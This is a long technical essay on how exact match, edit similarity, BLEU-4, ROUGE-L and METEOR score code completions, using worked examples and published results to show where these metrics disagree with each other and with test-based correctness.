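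Published papers give examples of completions that are equivalent to the developer's code but don't match it exactly. *IRCoCo* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that its models sometimes wrote `b==a` where the developer had written `a==b`, and that the metrics penalized this. *An Empirical Study on the Usage of BERT Models for Code Completion* (2021) mentions a missing pair of brackets and an extra pair of braces. The formulas score these three cases very differently.

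| Reference | Completion | ES | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a==b` | `b==a` | 0.500 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| `return (x+1);` | `return x+1;` | 0.846 | 0.377 | 0.833 | 0.656 |
| `return bitmap;` | `{return bitmap;}` | 0.875 | 0.495 | 0.750 | 0.920 |

METEOR penalizes two harmless missing tokens far more than two harmless extra ones because it weights recall heavily. BLEU-4 is low in both cases because the brackets and braces add or break up n-grams.

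The `b==a` case also limits the main result above. With `a==b` as the reference, the opposite test `a!=b` scores 0.750 on ES and 0.667 on ROUGE-L, so both metrics rank the wrong completion above `b==a`. It scores only 0.577 on BLEU-4 and 0.333 on METEOR, which both rank `b==a` higher. Neither completion shares two adjacent tokens with the reference, so these two rankings depend on single tokens, and `b==a` has all three. The pattern holds for longer names. If the reference is `item.price == limit`, the reversed `limit == item.price` scores higher than `item.price != limit` on BLEU-4 (0.562 to 0.532) and METEOR (0.892 to 0.750), but lower on ROUGE-L (0.6 to 0.8). BLEU-4 and METEOR therefore penalize an equivalent completion less when it only reorders the tokens than when it needs extra ones.

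**Correct short completions.** Exact match accepts these, but some of the other metrics score them too low. METEOR's penalty for scattered matches halves the score of a correct one-token completion, and some versions of BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L also mark down correct outputs of one to three tokens. For BLEU-4, Lin and Och's add-one rule avoids the loss if the totals for n-grams longer than the completion are left at 0 before one is added. Chen and Cherry's sixth technique, which predicts the precision of long n-grams from shorter ones, also gives 1 to a correct completion of two or three tokens.

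**Formatting.** The unspaced copy gets full marks from BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L and 0 from exact match, and here the token scores are right. In Python, however, spaces at the start of a line are part of the program. Suppose the hidden text is the last line of the loop and the line after it:

```
        total += item.price
    return total
```

If the model indents `return total` by four more spaces, the function returns during the first pass through the loop, with only one price added. Exact match is correctly 0. A lexer that discards all spacing produces the same seven tokens for both versions, so BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L are 1 and METEOR is 0.999. ES, counted from the cursor at the start of `total`, is 0.900, slightly higher than for the harmless unspaced copy. Python's own tokenizer marks changes of indentation with special tokens, and keeping them avoids this error.

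Token scores don't ignore all formatting. Python treats `print('done')` and `print("done")` as the same call, but a lexer normally keeps the quotation marks as part of the token. If the reference is `print("done")`, a model that writes `'done'` therefore gets the same BLEU-4 (0.5), ROUGE-L (0.75) and METEOR (0.639) as one that writes `"failed"`.

### The averaging rule

These single cases lead to a simple check on a whole table of results. Suppose a test set has N completions, of which k are exact matches, and a metric gives every completion a score between 0 and 1. If the metric gives each exact match a 1, the exact matches contribute k to the total. The other completions contribute 0 or more. So

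mean score ≥ k / N = EM

If a metric's mean score is below the exact match rate, the scoring program gives at least some exact matches less than the full score. For example, METEOR was lower than the exact match rate on Otten's one-token suggestions.

The check can reveal the fault but can't rule it out, because credit for wrong completions can hide it. Suppose 60% of completions are exact matches, and two thirds of those are a single token long. Under METEOR, the single-token matches score 0.5 and the longer ones score about 1. If the remaining completions average 0.4, the mean is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.56, which exposes the problem because it is below 0.60. If they average 0.6, the mean is 0.64 and nothing looks wrong, even though the single-token matches still score only 0.5.

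The rule also requires a plain average of one score per completion, and corpus-level BLEU isn't computed that way. Suppose four completions are correct lines of five tokens each, and a fifth has 20 tokens and shares none with its 20-token reference. Exact match is 0.8.

| Way of combining the five results | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.800 |
| Average weighted by reference length | 0.500 |
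| Pooled counts, no smoothing | 0.414 |

The weight of the long failure accounts for the two lower figures, since all four correct lines score 1 on their own. Chen and Cherry used the length-weighted average to compare translation systems.

Both figures must also cover the same completions, prepared in the same way. The 2021 study of BERT models reports 38% exact matches on one Java test set and an average BLEU-4 of 0.10. These figures don't conflict, because the study calculated BLEU-4 only for predictions of at least four tokens, and exact matches were more common among the shorter ones. Li and colleagues' *IRCoCo* study likewise omits BLEU below four tokens when it breaks results down by length. Removing comments before checking for exact matches but calculating ES on the raw text can create a similar gap.

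When the conditions do hold, the rule gives something more useful than a warning. The mean is the EM rate plus the share contributed by the misses, so the average score of the misses alone is

(mean − EM) / (1 − EM)

A model with an EM of 0.40 and an ES of 0.70 has an average ES of 0.50 on the completions that don't match exactly. Another model with the same overall ES and an EM of 0.55 averages 0.33 on its misses, so it matches the reference more often, but its misses are less similar to the reference on average.

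### How two models swap places

That split between hits and misses makes rankings change. Suppose three models each complete five lines and, for simplicity, every line has the same scores as the shopping-cart line. Model A matches three lines exactly and writes the unrelated `print(user.name)` for the other two. Model B always gets the operator wrong, and Model C always writes the equivalent rewrite.

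| Model | Correct lines | EM | ES | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: exact or far off | 3 of 5 | 0.600 | 0.642 | 0.677 | 0.673 | 0.637 |
| B: always a near miss | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0.947 | 0.532 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| C: always an equivalent rewrite | 5 of 5 | 0 | 0.654 | 0.357 | 0.667 | 0.721 |

Model A scores highest on exact match and BLEU-4. Model B, which never produces a correct line, scores highest on edit similarity, ROUGE-L and METEOR. Model C is the only one whose code always works, but it doesn't score highest on any of the five metrics.

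Suppose Model A writes either an exact match or an unrelated line, while Model B always writes a near miss. If an unrelated line scores a and a near miss scores b, A has the higher average ES, BLEU-4 or ROUGE-L once its share of exact matches exceeds (b − a) / (1 − a). For METEOR, the 1 in the denominator becomes 0.996.

| | ES | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the unrelated line (a) | 0.105 | 0.193 | 0.182 | 0.098 |
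| Score of the near miss (b) | 0.947 | 0.532 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Exact matches A needs to lead | 94% | 42% | 76% | 73% |

A model that is exactly right nine times out of ten and far off the tenth time can have a lower average ES than a model that is never exactly right but always close. BLEU-4 comes closest to exact match on short lines, because one wrong token breaks many of the n-grams it counts. That advantage largely disappears in a 50-token completion, where an output with one wrong token scores 0.949.

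Whether B should score higher depends on what the score is for. If the developer notices the mistake, ES is a fair measure of typing saved, because correcting `-=` takes one or two keystrokes, while the developer would have to delete an unrelated line entirely. But a wrong operator is much harder to notice than an unrelated line, and ES is a poor measure when the developer misses it.

The choice of score can decide a published ranking. The overall completion score in *CodeXGLUE* (2021) averages accuracy on single tokens with ES on whole lines, and leaves out the exact match rate for lines. Real models do rank differently on exact match and ES. In the results of Erfanian and colleagues, CodeLlama-13B scores higher than Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on exact match (0.473 to 0.462) but lower on ES (0.701 to 0.716), because its completions that aren't exact matches have an average ES of 0.43, compared with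 0.47 for Qwen's.

### How often each kind occurs

The formulas give the size of each disagreement but not how often it occurs. A researcher can count two of the four kinds without running any code. Correct short completions are the exact matches with fewer than four tokens, and harmless spacing differences are mostly the exact-match failures that become matches once a lexer has split both texts into tokens. Near misses and equivalent completions are harder to count because someone has to decide whether the code works.

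In the 2021 study of BERT models, one researcher read 1,200 predictions that were not exact matches, 100 from each of twelve test sets, looking for equivalent completions. A second researcher checked those the first had marked as equivalent. They found 35, or about 3%, and concluded that exact match was a precise measure of their models' performance.

The sample weakens that conclusion somewhat. The researchers drew 300 predictions from each of four bands of edit distance (counted in tokens and divided by length). In the band closest to the reference, 33 predictions (11%) were equivalent to it, compared with 2 of the other 900. The true rate of equivalent completions among a model's misses depends on how many of those misses fall close to the reference, and a better model probably has more of them there. The researchers also judged equivalence by reading the code, without running it.

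Benchmarks that target these disagreements can't show how often they occur either. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* introduces 3,117 pairs of programs, but they were chosen because their text and behaviour diverge. The paper also found that earlier test sets for code metrics contained few such pairs, so a metric could do well on those sets without being tested much on the hard cases. Erfanian and colleagues do report a rate, between 0.7% and 2.0% depending on the model, for completions that resemble the prepared faulty version more than the developer's code. That count includes only errors close to the one fault prepared for each case, so it is of little help in estimating how common near misses are in general.

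## Five scores measured on the same completions

The few published tables that give all five scores for the same completions come from outdated models. InCoder, the model in two of these tables, wrote about one line in five exactly as the developer did. The tables are still useful for studying the scores, because they are calculated the same way for any model's output.

### Two theses, two BLEU-4 scores

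In their June 2022 bachelor's theses at Delft, Otten and van der Heijden each scored InCoder's live Python suggestions in the Code4Me extension. The table shows their results on a 100-point scale, for all suggestions and for those that developers accepted.

| Score | Otten, all 4,164 | van der Heijden, all 4,166 | Otten, accepted 663 | van der Heijden, accepted 663 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 21.95 | 21.94 | 62.14 | 62.14 |
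| ES | 52.73 | 52.72 | 83.03 | 83.03 |
| ROUGE-L | 42.87 | 42.85 | 80.14 | 80.14 |
| BLEU-4 | 36.05 | 26.93 | 65.76 | 59.90 |
| METEOR | 42.33 | 30.11 | 72.63 | 65.99 |

The two sets of completions must be almost identical, because both EM figures correspond to 914 exact matches and three of the five scores for the accepted suggestions agree to two decimal places. Two extra suggestions can move an average by at most 0.05 points, so the gaps of 9 points in BLEU-4 and 12 in METEOR come from how the students calculated the scores. Anyone who mistook the two columns for two models would think one was 40% better on METEOR.

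Otten built a tokenizer that behaves like Python's own and warns that a different one would have changed the scores, but does not name a smoothing method. Van der Heijden names Lin and Och's smoothing but is less clear about the tokens. The datasets were prepared with InCoder's tokenizer, and van der Heijden suggests that a future tokenizer for the metrics should draw on knowledge of the programming language. This implies that the metrics counted InCoder's subword tokens, though van der Heijden does not say so directly.

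If that is right, the tokens could explain much of the gap. InCoder's tokens average about five characters in van der Heijden's Python files, while Otten puts the average Python token at 3.8 characters. Completions contain fewer tokens when the tokens are longer, so more completions fall below four tokens. Longer tokens also reduce partial credit. If the reference is `item.price` and the model writes `item.cost`, two of the three lexer tokens match. With a subword tokenizer that keeps the dot with the name, only one of two matches.

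Most of the suggestions were not exact matches, and the two METEOR averages differ widely on these. Subtracting the accepted suggestions from van der Heijden's totals leaves an average METEOR of 23.3 for the rejected ones, compared with 36.6 in Otten's thesis. Of the rejected suggestions, 14% were exact matches. Under the 2005 formula, an exact match scores between 0.5 and 1, so differences in how the two programs scored exact matches could account for at most 7 of the 13 points. The rest must come from how they scored the other completions.

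The two theses' average ROUGE-L scores over 663 suggestions match to two decimals. ROUGE-L counts tokens too, so this would be unlikely if the students had supplied different tokens. Both probably used a ROUGE program that splits the text itself, as Google's package does by default. Neither thesis confirms this, but Otten's results for one-token suggestions support it. ROUGE-L precision for these is 45.43 and recall is 39.97, and exact matches make up 29.62 points of each. The other suggestions therefore contribute 15.8 points of precision and 10.4 points of recall. A one-token suggestion that isn't an exact match should cover at most half of its reference, so they should contribute no more than 7.9 points of recall. Unless differences in spacing caused the excess, ROUGE-L was counting different tokens from those Otten used to measure length.

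### Scores by length

Otten also groups the suggestions by their length in tokens. The table gives some of the groups.

| Tokens | Suggestions | EM | ES | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 638 | 29.62 | 45.22 | 18.97 | 41.22 | 17.72 |
| 2 | 614 | 27.52 | 56.18 | 37.28 | 38.87 | 42.73 |
| 3 | 502 | 34.46 | 62.83 | 45.20 | 52.89 | 52.45 |
| 4 | 590 | 19.66 | 55.82 | 44.41 | 45.44 | 46.62 |
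| 5 | 369 | 18.70 | 55.34 | 42.79 | 45.47 | 48.70 |
| More than 10 | 466 | 8.58 | 43.81 | 27.14 | 35.89 | 42.21 |

As suggestions lengthen from one token to two, exact match falls by 2 points while BLEU-4 nearly doubles and METEOR more than doubles. The longest suggestions score far higher on METEOR than the one-token ones, although the one-token suggestions are more than three times as likely to match exactly.

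In the top row, BLEU-4 and METEOR both break the averaging rule from the previous section. The exact matches averaged at most 0.64 on BLEU-4 and 0.60 on METEOR.

Otten's BLEU-4 score of 18.97 is most consistent with NLTK's version of Lin and Och's smoothing rule, which gives a correct single token 0.595. The exact matches would then contribute 17.6 points, and the remaining 1.4 could come from suggestions that were right but too short. The other NLTK settings fit badly. Method 4 gives a correct token full credit, so the average would be at least 29.62. Method 1 gives it only 0.178, which is far too little to reach 18.97. Method 3 would require nearly every wrong suggestion to be the correct half of a two-token line. If both students used Lin and Och's rule, the tokenizer is the most likely reason their BLEU-4 scores differ.

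In Otten's data, 1,754 of the 4,164 suggestions (42%) have fewer than four tokens, and 531 of those are exact matches. Giving those 531 full credit would raise the overall BLEU-4 from 36.05 to about 39.7, if we are right to assume NLTK's version of the rule.

The cursor's position also matters. Otten lists the ten most common trigger points, the words and symbols after which the extension automatically made a suggestion. Three are enough to show the effect.

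| Suggestion made after | Cases | EM | ES | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 111 | 45.05 | 63.58 | 42.95 | 60.93 | 46.83 |
| `if` | 172 | 24.42 | 61.98 | 42.28 | 55.91 | 51.29 |
| `+` | 84 | 15.48 | 54.97 | 40.89 | 56.01 | 48.80 |

METEOR is lowest after `return` of the three trigger points, although suggestions there are exactly right almost three times as often as those after `+`. BLEU-4 is nearly the same for all three, and after `return` it is again below the exact match rate. This is likely because many functions return a single name or constant, such as `None`, and a correct suggestion that short gets only partial credit. Otten does not break the trigger points down by length, so this is a guess. ES and ROUGE-L are highest after `return`, as is exact match.

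### Exact match rates above the average score

The averaging rule also reveals the problem in van der Heijden's accepted suggestions, where EM is 62.14 and BLEU-4 is 59.90. Even if all the other accepted suggestions scored 0 on BLEU-4, the exact matches could average no more than 0.96 on it. The others average 0.55 on ES, so their BLEU-4 scores almost certainly average above 0. If that average were 0.3, the exact matches would average only 0.78.

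For the same 663 suggestions, Otten's BLEU-4 is 65.76, which passes the check. But the one-token row shows that Otten's program also marks down correct completions. The overall score hides this loss because imperfect suggestions receive partial credit.

The problem is more widespread in the TypeScript study by van Dam and colleagues, which has 153,147 line-completion tasks. To test whether type annotations and comments help a model complete code, they made versions of the same code with the original annotations, with none, and with as many as the compiler could infer, then varied which comments they kept. They fine-tuned UniXcoder and CodeGPT on each version and used InCoder without further training. Their line-completion tables contain 21 combinations of model and code version.

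In 12 of the 21 cases, average BLEU-4 is lower than the exact match rate, and in two of those METEOR is too. The largest gap is for UniXcoder on untyped code with only the multi-line comments kept, where EM is 69.28, METEOR 67.65 and BLEU-4 63.78. Van Dam and colleagues averaged one score per completion and prepared the text the same way for every metric, so the averaging rule applies. They report using Lin and Och's smoothing and the 2005 METEOR weights. The 2005 formula gives short exact matches less than a full score, and the low BLEU-4 averages suggest that their smoothing program did too.

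As a result, BLEU-4 and METEOR understate improvements from additional exact matches. The table shows how much each score rose when the researchers removed the original type annotations.

| Model | EM | ES | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | +6.47 | +5.94 | +5.49 | +3.38 | +2.86 |
| CodeGPT | +3.10 | +2.38 | +1.88 | +0.78 | +0.23 |
| InCoder | +1.26 | +1.57 | +1.56 | +0.81 | +1.05 |

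Removing annotations also shortens some references, which would put more correct completions in the range where they get lower BLEU-4 and METEOR scores. Keeping or removing comments doesn't change the references, but the change in METEOR still lags the change in EM. Keeping multi-line comments raised CodeGPT's EM from 63.39 to 66.90, while its METEOR fell from 67.03 to 66.95.

All 15 changes in the table have the same sign, so the five scores support the same conclusion about type annotations. Van Dam and colleagues noted that the metrics mostly moved together, and took this as a reason to look for measures that better reflect a completion's value to developers. The agreement is also weaker evidence than five independent tests would give, because all five scores compare the same two pieces of text.

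### When two models change places

As the previous section showed, a model with more exact matches can have a lower ES than another model if its other completions are less similar to the reference. In published results, this usually happens when the two models' exact match rates are close.

In *UniXcoder*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested six models on completing whole lines of Python and Java. On Python, the models ranked in the same order by exact match and edit similarity. On Java, the two rankings differed only in the order of GPT-2, which was trained on ordinary text, and PLBART, which was trained to restore damaged code and text. GPT-2 had slightly more exact matches, but PLBART had higher edit similarity.

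Van Dam and colleagues found a wider split on untyped code without comments. UniXcoder led CodeGPT by about two points on exact match, but CodeGPT led on all four other scores. Some of its lead on BLEU-4 and METEOR could come from how those scores treat short exact matches, but its lead on ES can't, because ES gives every exact match a 1. The last column of the table shows the average ES of the completions that were not exact matches.

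| Test | Model | EM | ES | ES of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java lines | GPT-2 | 27.50 | 60.36 | 45.3 |
| | PLBART | 26.97 | 61.59 | 47.4 |
| Untyped TypeScript lines | UniXcoder | 65.32 | 79.62 | 41.2 |
| | CodeGPT | 63.39 | 80.38 | 46.4 |

Whether UniXcoder or CodeGPT scores higher also depends on the version of the code. CodeGPT leads on all five scores when the code has its original type annotations and no comments, and UniXcoder leads on all five when the code has no annotations and keeps all comments. When only single-line comments remain, UniXcoder leads on EM, ES and BLEU-4, and CodeGPT leads on ROUGE-L and METEOR.

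Guo and colleagues found larger reversals on a related task, writing code from an English description. CodeGPT beat PLBART on exact match (20.10 to 18.75), but PLBART was ahead on BLEU-4 (36.69 to 32.79). UniXcoder beat the larger CodeT5-base by 0.3 points on exact match but trailed it by 2.5 on BLEU-4. The researchers attributed UniXcoder's lower BLEU-4 to its smaller size and to having less paired text and code in training. Neither reason explains why UniXcoder still had more exact matches.

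Which test is harder for a single model can also depend on the score used. Van der Heijden ran InCoder on more than a million gaps per language in Python and JavaScript files from popular GitHub projects. The table gives the results when the model received only the code before the gap, and when it received the code on both sides.

| Test | EM | ES | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
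| Python, code before the gap | 41.01 | 70.82 | 45.13 | 56.94 | 49.47 |
| JavaScript, code before the gap | 43.83 | 70.84 | 46.39 | 51.83 | 51.03 |
| Python, code on both sides | 51.23 | 78.09 | 54.01 | 66.12 | 58.92 |
| JavaScript, code on both sides | 52.00 | 76.48 | 53.47 | 59.32 | 58.60 |

With only the code before the gap, JavaScript scores higher than Python on exact match, BLEU-4 and METEOR, and about the same on edit similarity, but Python scores 5 points higher on ROUGE-L. With the code on both sides of the gap, JavaScript scores higher only on exact match.

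Punctuation may explain the ROUGE-L result. A random cut in a JavaScript line often leaves only a semicolon or closing brackets to write, and a ROUGE-L implementation that deletes punctuation gives a correct `});` a score of 0. The cuts at trigger points fit this explanation, because a name or value usually follows a dot or `return`. For JavaScript with code on both sides, EM is almost the same at trigger points (51.91) as at random cuts, but ROUGE-L is 72.13 instead of 59.32. For Python, ROUGE-L rises by only 5 points.

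### When the scores agree

Large differences between models usually show up in every score. In *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Transformer Models for Code Completion*, Ciniselli, Cooper and colleagues (2021) extended their 2021 study of BERT models by comparing RoBERTa, the model from that study, with T5, which can predict how many tokens are missing. They tested both on Java methods and on methods from Android apps, hiding the end of a statement, a construct such as the condition of an `if`, or a block of up to two statements. They measured exact matches, BLEU with maximum n-gram lengths of one to four tokens, and edit distance in tokens. T5 scored better than RoBERTa in all 36 comparisons.

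T5's lead over RoBERTa varied widely between scores. On the ends of Java statements, T5 got 61.0% exactly right and RoBERTa 38.9%, a ratio of 1.6. BLEU-1 was 0.83 against 0.60, a ratio of 1.4, while BLEU-4 was 0.47 against 0.10, a ratio of nearly 5. BLEU-4 leaves out predictions of fewer than four tokens, and RoBERTa got worse much faster than T5 as the gaps grew longer.

T5 also had closer misses. Its average edit distance, divided by length, was 0.16, compared with 0.35 for RoBERTa. These correspond to average similarities of 0.84 and 0.65, so the predictions that weren't exact matches averaged about 0.59 for T5 and 0.43 for RoBERTa.

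Van der Heijden's main result is that giving InCoder the code after the gap as well as before it raised all five scores in all eight versions of the test (both languages, with and without comments, at random cuts and at trigger points). Exact match rose by 8 to 14 points and ES by 6 to 11.

### How often EM and ES disagree in a 2026 table

Newer papers usually compare only EM and ES, and the table in Dai and colleagues' study is large enough to count the disagreements between the two scores. It gives both for 17 models, counting differently trained versions separately, on 3,000 Java and 3,000 Python completions from RepoBench, a benchmark of project-wide completion.

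Seventeen models make 136 pairs per language. EM and ES rank a pair in opposite orders 7 times for Java and 8 times for Python, or 15 of 272 pairs (5.5%). All 15 pairs are within 2.13 points in EM. Among the 38 pairs that close, leaving out one exact tie, the two scores disagree on 15. On this benchmark, the choice of score therefore rarely matters for models far apart, but it often decides the order of models close together.

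The top two models are one of the close pairs. Dai and colleagues applied their training method, IntentCoder, to a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model. On Java, the Qwen version leads on EM (42.47 to 41.60) and the DeepSeek version leads on ES (77.64 to 77.52). The EM difference is 26 completions out of 3,000. At an exact match rate of about 35%, sampling error gives each model's score a 95% margin of about 1.7 points, so many of the 15 reversals may be chance. A paired test on the individual completions could settle more of them, but it can't be run from a table of averages.

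The two-point limit applies only to this table. Exact matches are rare in long completions such as whole function bodies, so ES there depends mostly on the misses, and models can differ by much more in the two scores.

The training reward can also affect exact match (EM) and edit similarity (ES) differently. On Python, the version that Dai and colleagues rewarded only for exact matches had almost the same EM as the version without the edit-distance reward, but a lower ES (67.73 versus 68.97).

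The four weakest models on Java have almost the same exact match (EM) scores, but their edit similarity (ES) scores differ by up to 20 points, so exact match can miss differences between models.

| Model | EM | ES | ES of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 12.40 | 48.50 | 41.2 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 12.13 | 45.39 | 37.9 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 12.20 | 29.78 | 20.0 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 12.20 | 28.59 | 18.7 |

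An average of 19 or 20 for the misses is very low. Outputs that ran far past the end of the line or weren't code at all would produce such a figure, but Dai and colleagues don't say which it was. The CodeLlama models also have a higher identifier F1, at 34 to 36 compared with 25 for the StarCoder2 models, so the difference is not only in spacing or punctuation. Exact match alone gives no reason to prefer any of these four models.

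## Overlap scores compared with test results

The earlier sections compared a completion with a reference as text. A test instead runs the code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. For a shopping cart with items priced 2 and 3, a test can require a total of 5. The line `total -= item.price` gives −5 and fails, while `total = total + item.price` passes.

To find out whether overlap scores reflect correctness, researchers generate many programs with a model, run the tests on each one, and score each one against the reference. If the scores are good evidence of correctness, passing programs should score higher than failing ones.

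The usual way to report test results is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k outputs for a problem passes every test. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 1 this is c/n, so pass@1, averaged over all problems, is the ordinary pass rate.

### Programs written for the same problem

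Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They calculated BLEU for every HumanEval program from their largest Codex model, then compared the scores of passing and failing programs within each problem. The two groups' scores overlapped considerably in each of the four randomly chosen problems they plotted.

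The reference passes all its tests, so a program that fails one must behave differently from it. BLEU therefore ranks a pair wrongly when it scores a failing program above a passing one. Chen and colleagues concluded that a model with a better BLEU score may not write correct code more often, although they give no figure for how much the scores of passing and failing programs overlap.

*CodeBERTScore* has such figures for four languages. Its developers used HumanEval problems translated into Java, C++ and JavaScript as well as the Python originals, with outputs from a later Codex model. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which they calculated only on pairs of programs for the same problem:

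τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all such pairs)

A metric with a tau of 0 orders pairs no better than guessing. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, so a metric with a tau of 0.5 orders 75% of pairs correctly.

| Score | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.481 | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.248 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.471 | 0.046 | 0.391 | 0.118 |
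| ROUGE-L | 0.508 | 0.258 | 0.338 | 0.271 |
| METEOR | 0.558 | 0.301 | 0.418 | 0.324 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.553 | 0.327 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

BLEU orders 74% of pairs correctly in Java but only 56% in C++. METEOR beats BLEU and ROUGE-L in every language and roughly ties with CodeBERTScore, which needs a neural network. METEOR's emphasis on recall may help, because a program that leaves out a step usually fails, while an extra step can be harmless. The CodeBERTScore paper also uses a recall-heavy version of its metric for this experiment. METEOR's worst fault is that it halves the score of a correct one-token completion, but this hardly matters for whole functions.

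One of the paper's examples is a Java function that returns the position of an item in a list. A version that only returns whether the item is in the list keeps most of the original text, and BLEU and CrystalBLEU both score it above a correct version with a differently written loop.

### Strong agreement for models, weak agreement for programs

In *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation*, Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024) found both strong and weak agreement between overlap scores and test results in one benchmark, RepoExec, which consists of 355 Python functions from real projects. The model writes each function's body from its signature, its description and the project code it depends on. The reference solutions average 78 tokens, and the functions average about 99 tests each.

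They compared ES, BLEU and CodeBLEU with pass@1. On average, all three scores tracked pass@1 closely, and CodeBLEU came closest, with a Pearson correlation of 0.92. But the scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped considerably.

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose passing programs have an average score of 0.60 and failing ones 0.50, and that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.20. A model's average score then depends only on its pass rate:

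average score = 0.50 + 0.10 × pass rate

A model that passes 20% of the time averages 0.52, and one that passes 40% of the time averages 0.54. If each model writes 3,550 programs (ten for each of 355 functions) and the programs are independent, chance variation in the difference between the two averages is about 0.005. The gap of 0.02 is four times as large, so the better model almost always has the higher average. Across many such models, average scores and pass rates fall close to a straight line.

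The average scores of passing and failing programs differ by half a standard deviation of the scores of single programs. A randomly chosen passing program outscores a randomly chosen failing one only 64% of the time. If a researcher accepts every program that scores above 0.55 from the model with the 40% pass rate, they accept 60% of the passing programs and 40% of the failing ones, and half of the accepted programs are wrong.

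Averaging removes the variation between programs but keeps the small difference between the groups. It also makes models with similar pass rates hard to tell apart. In this example, if two models' pass rates differ by two points, their average scores differ by 0.002, which is less than the chance variation.

Naik tested ten models on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, and found the same contrast. Across individual programs, the correlation between ES and passing the tests was 0.186, so ES accounts for about 3.5% of the variation. The correlation between the ten models' average ES and their pass rates, calculated from the published averages, is 0.85 on HumanEval and 0.81 on MBPP. The MBPP figure falls to 0.64 without the two models that passed less than 3% of the time.

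Even models with very different pass rates can change places.

| Benchmark | Model | Pass rate | ES | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | StarChat2-15B | 36.6% | 0.191 | 0.111 |
| | WizardCoder-13B | 2.4% | 0.255 | 0.058 |
| MBPP | CodeGemma-7B | 49.4% | 0.229 | 0.085 |
| | CodeLlama-13B | 2.7% | 0.239 | 0.032 |
| MBPP | GPT-4 | 80.2% | 0.458 | 0.301 |
| | CodeQwen1.5-7B | 61.9% | 0.474 | 0.317 |

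In the first two pairs, ES is higher for a model that almost never writes a working program than for one that often does, while BLEU ranks the two correctly. In the third pair, both scores are higher for the weaker model. Extra text around a working function could explain the low ES of StarChat2 and CodeGemma, because it makes the output longer without affecting the test results, but Naik doesn't examine the cause.

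A correlation of 0.92 therefore supports using overlap scores to roughly rank models on the same benchmark, but not to decide whether a particular completion is correct.

### Exact match on short snippets

Exact match is a poor guide to whether a whole function is correct, because two programmers rarely write the same twenty lines. GPT-4 passed the tests on 109 of the 164 HumanEval problems but matched the reference on only 9. On MBPP it passed 206 of 257 and matched one. Naik found that exact match gave two models the same result on 98.8% of comparisons, nearly always because neither matched the reference.

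Liguori and colleagues worked with much shorter code, closer to the length of a completion. Their models translated English descriptions into the small pieces of code that security testers use in trial attacks, which average 4.75 tokens in assembly and 11.9 in Python. The researchers compared 23 automatic metrics with human judgments of correctness. Several of the researchers read each snippet and settled disagreements, marking it correct if it did what the description asked, whether or not it resembled the reference.

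They found 53% of the assembly snippets and 59% of the Python snippets correct. The table gives the average scores of both groups and the range of Pearson correlations for the study's two models. The paper calls edit similarity "edit distance", on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Score | Assembly, correct | Assembly, wrong | Python, correct | Python, wrong | Correlation, assembly | Correlation, Python |
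|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.78 to 0.81 | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| ES | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.57 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.66 to 0.69 | 0.49 to 0.50 |
| METEOR | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.61 to 0.68 | 0.38 to 0.55 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.13 |

Exact match never accepts a wrong snippet here, but it rejects 21% of the correct ones in assembly and 57% in Python. Assembly has a small set of instructions with a fixed layout, so there are few other ways to write the same thing, and exact match has the highest correlation of all 23 metrics. Python allows more variation, and edit similarity does best there.

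BLEU-4 has almost no correlation with correctness on single snippets. Liguori and colleagues attribute this to how short the code is. Many correct snippets have fewer than four tokens, and the researchers computed BLEU with NLTK, which gives such snippets almost 0 without smoothing. They don't name a smoothing method, so the result is strong evidence against a common way of running BLEU-4 on short code, but it doesn't show how a well-smoothed version would perform.

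The study also has limits. The researchers judged correctness by reading the snippets instead of running them. The snippets were attack code, which is unusual Python with many numbers and operations on single bits. The models were old and fairly weak. A stronger model might make fewer obvious mistakes, so more of its failures would be near misses.

### Completion benchmarks that run the code

The task in *Learning Deep Semantics for Test Completion* (Nie, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) is the closest to ordinary code completion. The models complete Java test methods, the small functions that developers write to check other code. A model receives the method under test and the statements written so far, and predicts the next statement. The researchers inserted each prediction into its test method, then compiled and ran the method. A prediction counts as runnable if it causes no errors or failed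 checks.

The evaluation covered 25,074 statements where the developer's own version ran successfully. A prediction identical to the developer's statement therefore also runs, which makes the comparison with exact match simple.

| Model | Compiles | Runs | EM | BLEU | ES | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, fine-tuned | 54.84 | 17.62 | 14.38 | 39.26 | 61.36 | 63.15 |
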